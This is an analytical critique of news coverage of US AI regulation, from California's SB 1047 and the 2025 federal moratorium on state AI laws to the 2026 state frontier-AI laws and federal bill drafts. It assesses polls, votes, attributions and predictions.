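Axios attributed "stifle innovation" to OpenAI, but the phrase may not be quite the company's own. In its August 21 letter, OpenAI used those words when relaying a warning from Pelosi and other members of Congress. OpenAI itself predicted that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation". The meaning is close, and Axios might have had another statement from the company, but the attribution makes one warning look like two independent ones.

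CJR's August article had the opposite balance. It quoted nine critics or groups of critics, mostly from other outlets' reporting, and only one supporter, Wiener. It was also much longer and explained the disagreement about liability. Car makers are liable for defective cars, but search engines generally aren't liable for what people do with the results, and it isn't obvious which of them an AI model resembles. The article also included a law professor, Gabriel Weil, who wanted developers to be liable even for harms they couldn't have foreseen. CJR made the same mistake as KQED about when the attorney general could sue.

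### Where Axios judged for itself

Axios suggested in the August story that Musk's motives "could be more complicated than a simple desire for regulation." Its evidence was that he had called for a six-month pause in AI development while his own AI work went ahead, "often with fewer safeguards than rivals". The point about the pause is fair, but Axios gave no source or example for the claim about safeguards. Musk was then building a huge computing cluster in Memphis, so the bill could well have covered his own company. That makes his support look more sincere, unless he expected the rules to slow his rivals more. xAI's later lawsuit against Colorado shows that he doesn't welcome every state AI law.

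Axios didn't scrutinize others in the story as it did Musk. It didn't mention that the Future of Life Institute, Klein's employer, had published the letter calling for the pause. Context reported that Pelosi's husband held between $16 million and $80 million in stock and options in Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to a 2023 disclosure. Her office replied that she owns no stocks and isn't involved in the transactions. These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong, but Axios should have covered them if it was going to raise Musk's motives.

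The story's last line was that California was determined to be first "while Congress drags its feet." Congress had passed no comparable law. OpenAI supported several federal bills, but by its own description they would have backed a federal safety institute, research computing and AI education, with no mention of safety duties for developers. "Drags its feet" also implies that Congress should already have acted. Wiener held that view, while the Chamber of Commerce thought such rules were premature.

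## The 2025 moratorium: votes, polls and predictions

Congress took up AI regulation in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI themselves. The moratorium went through three versions in under six weeks, each weaker as written than the one before.

### From a ban to a condition

The first version, which the House approved on May 22, would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term covered any program built on machine learning or statistical modeling whose score or recommendation materially influenced a human decision, so it could have included ordinary credit-scoring software. As R Street Institute explains, states could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to deploy, and laws that treated AI the same as other tools doing comparable work. They could have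 enforced a general ban on deceptive advertising, for example, but probably not a rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves.

Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. But the Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, got around the rule by making the ban a condition of money from BEAD, a $42 billion federal program to extend broadband. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, accepted the new wording, and the moratorium became a "temporary pause".

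It was unclear how much money a state would lose by refusing the pause. The bill included $500 million for AI projects under BEAD, an average of $10 million a state. Axios (2025) reported on June 23 that opponents thought the whole $42 billion was at risk, an average of $840 million a state. They argued that the administration could cancel existing grants and restart them only for states that agreed to the pause. A large state might well have given up $10 million to keep its AI laws, but hardly $840 million. Cruz's office didn't respond to Axios, so readers got only the opponents' interpretation.

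Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed both versions, then negotiated a third with Cruz. It would have lasted five years, exempted certain state laws, and applied only to states that took some of the $500 million, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter July 2 2025* (2025). Advocacy groups argued that Tennessee would still lose its protections for children and artists through a loophole, and Blackburn backed out. In a statement printed in full in Hendrix's *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (2025), she said Congress should pass its own laws on children's safety and privacy before blocking the states'. She joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and fellow Republican Susan Collins in offering an amendment to delete the moratorium.

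### What the 99–1 vote measured

The Senate adopted that amendment 99–1 on July 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium. Axios reported that day that Cruz himself had voted to remove it, and Hendrix cites a Politico report that a visibly frustrated Cruz had urged the other senators to do the same.

The count therefore can't measure how many senators opposed the idea. Once the deal with Blackburn collapsed, supporters had little to gain from a vote they expected to lose. They also had a much larger bill to protect, which the Senate passed 51–50 with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. One more Republican defection over AI would have defeated it.

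A contested vote might have been close. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so they needed four Republicans to remove the moratorium if everyone voted. Axios and Inside Privacy name three who were against it: Blackburn, Collins and Josh Hawley. Others may have been ready to join them, since Republicans who had championed BEAD were still working out how the provision would affect their states' grants.

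The vote shows that by July 1 almost nobody thought the moratorium was worth defending. That was a big change from May, when a Republican staffer told Axios that it had a solid chance in the Senate because few senators had come out against it. The staffer was right that the Byrd rule might not kill it, but underestimated how many people would object once they noticed it. Opponents eventually included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Even so, Representative Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee where the moratorium began, promised to keep working on preemption.

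### The arguments, and why Republicans split

Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies, and that China would benefit. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, which Meta backs, told Axios that American innovation would be "buried under a patchwork of red tape". No supporter quoted in these Axios stories named a state law that had put an American company behind a Chinese one.

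They often cited the 1,000 or more AI bills that legislators had introduced in 2025. Most bills never pass, so this is a poor measure of the burden. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted a little over 75 enacted measures in 26 states, according to the May edition of Axios's newsletter, and those covered subjects as different as deepfakes and copyright. (The same edition wrongly dated the Colorado AI Act to February.)

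R Street also offered a closer precedent than the 1978 airline law. In 1998 Congress stopped states from taxing internet access without imposing a federal tax instead, and the internet did well. But states give up much less when they lose one kind of tax than when they lose nearly all their laws aimed at a technology.

Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's Democratic attorney general, gave a good short answer to the patchwork argument. He told Axios that he was sympathetic to it but that the real choice was "a patchwork from 50 states against the overwhelming likelihood of nothing." He said that when he served in Congress, House leaders blocked every AI bill, including narrow bipartisan ones. R Street replied that the states' general laws would still have applied under the moratorium. That's a fair point about harms those laws already cover, but a weaker one about new harms, such as a lab training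 a dangerous model.

Republicans disagreed partly because they had different states in mind. Vance said on a podcast that he didn't want California's "progressive regulations" to control AI, but did want to protect country musicians in Nashville, according to Axios (2025). Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 against cloning singers' voices. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, worried that the moratorium would block Texas and Florida laws meant to stop social media companies from censoring conservatives. His concern was plausible because those companies moderate posts largely with automated systems, though a law that covered human moderators equally might have survived. A ban on state AI laws would have made no distinction between California's laws and the ones these Republicans liked.

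Hawley, the House Freedom Caucus and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, also opposed the moratorium. Cruz supported it, as did David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who thought it would help hold back "AI Doomerism". Axios's June newsletters made clear that the disagreement was as much about the power of technology companies as about states' rights.

Fried has no confirmed credit on any of these stories. The May 27 edition mentions an exclusive of hers, but it was about Meta reorganizing its AI teams.

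### Two polls that asked different things

Axios's July 3 article on the push for national rules gave one sentence each to two polls. The Pew Research Center ran the first, and *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes its methods. Morning Consult ran the other for TechNet, a network of technology executives, which published the questions and answers in its *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025).

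| | Pew | TechNet and Morning Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Pew itself | TechNet |
| Dates | August 12–18, 2024 | June 3–4, 2025 |
| Sample | 5,410 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling of addresses | 2,065 registered voters, online |
| Question | Is the bigger worry that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | One national policy on AI development, or fifty state policies? |
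| Result | About 60% not far enough | 71% national, 29% state |

Axios called Pew's survey an April study because Pew published it then, but the interviews took place in August 2024, while California was still amending SB 1047 and nine months before the House passed the moratorium. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans worried about too little regulation. But 62 percent of the public had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. People who wanted more regulation and doubted Washington might have preferred to leave it to the states, but Pew asked about the U.S. government and didn't mention the states.

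TechNet's question had a different problem. Respondents had to choose between "a single national development policy" and "50 individual states mandating their own", with no way to say they didn't know. The previous question, about a national standard, let them decline to give an opinion, and 22 percent did. TechNet's question also didn't specify what the national policy would be, so people who wanted strict federal safety rules and people who wanted light regulation would both have picked it. Respondents couldn't choose to have neither state nor federal rules, which is what the moratorium offered.

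TechNet repeated the question after asking nine others. Six of the nine mentioned the 1,000 state bills, and only one gave the case for letting states lead. Support for a national policy rose to 76 percent, the figure TechNet put in its headline. The slanted questions had a limited effect, since 71 percent had already chosen a national policy before hearing most of them. The choice offered probably influenced people more, because fifty separate policies sound messy to almost anyone.

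Axios reported that most Americans "support a national AI standard" and think a patchwork would make it harder to compete with China. The first claim is a fair summary of the answers, though the respondents were registered voters. The second is a little too strong, because 67 percent said they were very or somewhat *concerned* that it would, in reply to a question that described the state laws as a "fragmented system" and China as an adversary. Axios named TechNet but didn't tell readers that it represents the industry.

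The two results are compatible, because a person who fears that the government will do too little and wants one strong federal law would have given the majority answer to both questions. Seventy percent of TechNet's respondents agreed that national standards could still let states deal with their own residents' concerns, which sounds more like a federal minimum than a ban on state laws.

Common Sense Media did poll Americans about the ban. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported on May 29 that Americans across the political spectrum strongly opposed it. The group was campaigning against the moratorium, so its poll deserves as much caution as TechNet's, but Axios's article would have been more balanced if it had included both.

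### The predictions

In the July 3 article, Eric Kashdan of the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit, expected Congress to give up on stopping the states and pass federal AI rules. Other advocates expected standalone bills to preempt state laws. Axios added, without attribution, that federal rules were unlikely to go as far as the states' consumer protections. All three named sources opposed the moratorium, so their forecasts were partly hopes or warnings.

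States kept passing AI laws. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) predicted that it might inspire other states to act, which would put pressure on Congress. That December, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier models, with wording nearly identical to SB 53, according to people who told Axios (2025) about the document. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

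In June 2025, R Street had used bills in New York and Illinois as its example of a coming patchwork. The three laws turned out fairly similar, though they differ in some details. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident in California but 72 hours in New York, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains. A company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours, so the patchwork has been a real but modest burden for frontier models.

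Kashdan was wrong that Congress would leave the states alone. By November 2025 House Republican leaders were preparing a new proposal, and the White House pushed to put preemption in the annual defense bill, but Congress refused. People who expected a standalone bill were also partly wrong, because supporters had again tried to attach preemption to a must-pass bill.

Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) described it in the first sentence as an order "to override state AI laws", which an executive order cannot do by itself. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, the commerce secretary to list state laws that conflicted with the order, and the White House to draft a preemption bill for Congress. It also threatened states' remaining BEAD money, which Cruz had also used as leverage.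 The rest of the article explained this accurately.

Six months later, the White House had given no sign of suing a state over its AI law or withholding money, and legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026). Informal pressure worked better, at least on Republicans. Axios reported in March 2026 that a White House memo had helped kill a bill in Utah and that Florida's House speaker had refused to take up one that Governor Ron DeSantis supported.

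On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the nearest thing to the predicted standalone bill. The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, it included federal rules. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

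Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the new standards. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter AI rules, objected that the draft would turn the minimum the states had set into a maximum. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) described it as the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption. On frontier safety, then, the draft roughly matched the state laws, and its main drawback was that it would have stopped states from going further. It did less than many states on child safety and consumer protection, as Axios had predicted.

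By December the proposals had changed a great deal. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them, none of which would override stronger state laws:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations of advanced models, but no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who co-led the original version, is not formally a sponsor of this one.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
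- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

MONITOR and SAFE would both require more of frontier developers than SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 does. If Congress passed either, Axios's prediction of weaker federal rules would be wrong for frontier models, though it could still be right for consumer protections, which the prediction was about.

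Kashdan predicted that the Senate vote would lead to pressure for federal rules. That pressure has come, but probably not because of the vote. Bullock traces the shift in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding standards that would leave states free to add their own, citing that summer's incidents involving AI agents. Two of the groups that signed, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Issue One, had supplied named sources for Axios's July 2025 article.

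Pressure has not yet led to a law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The three December proposals were still proposals, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.
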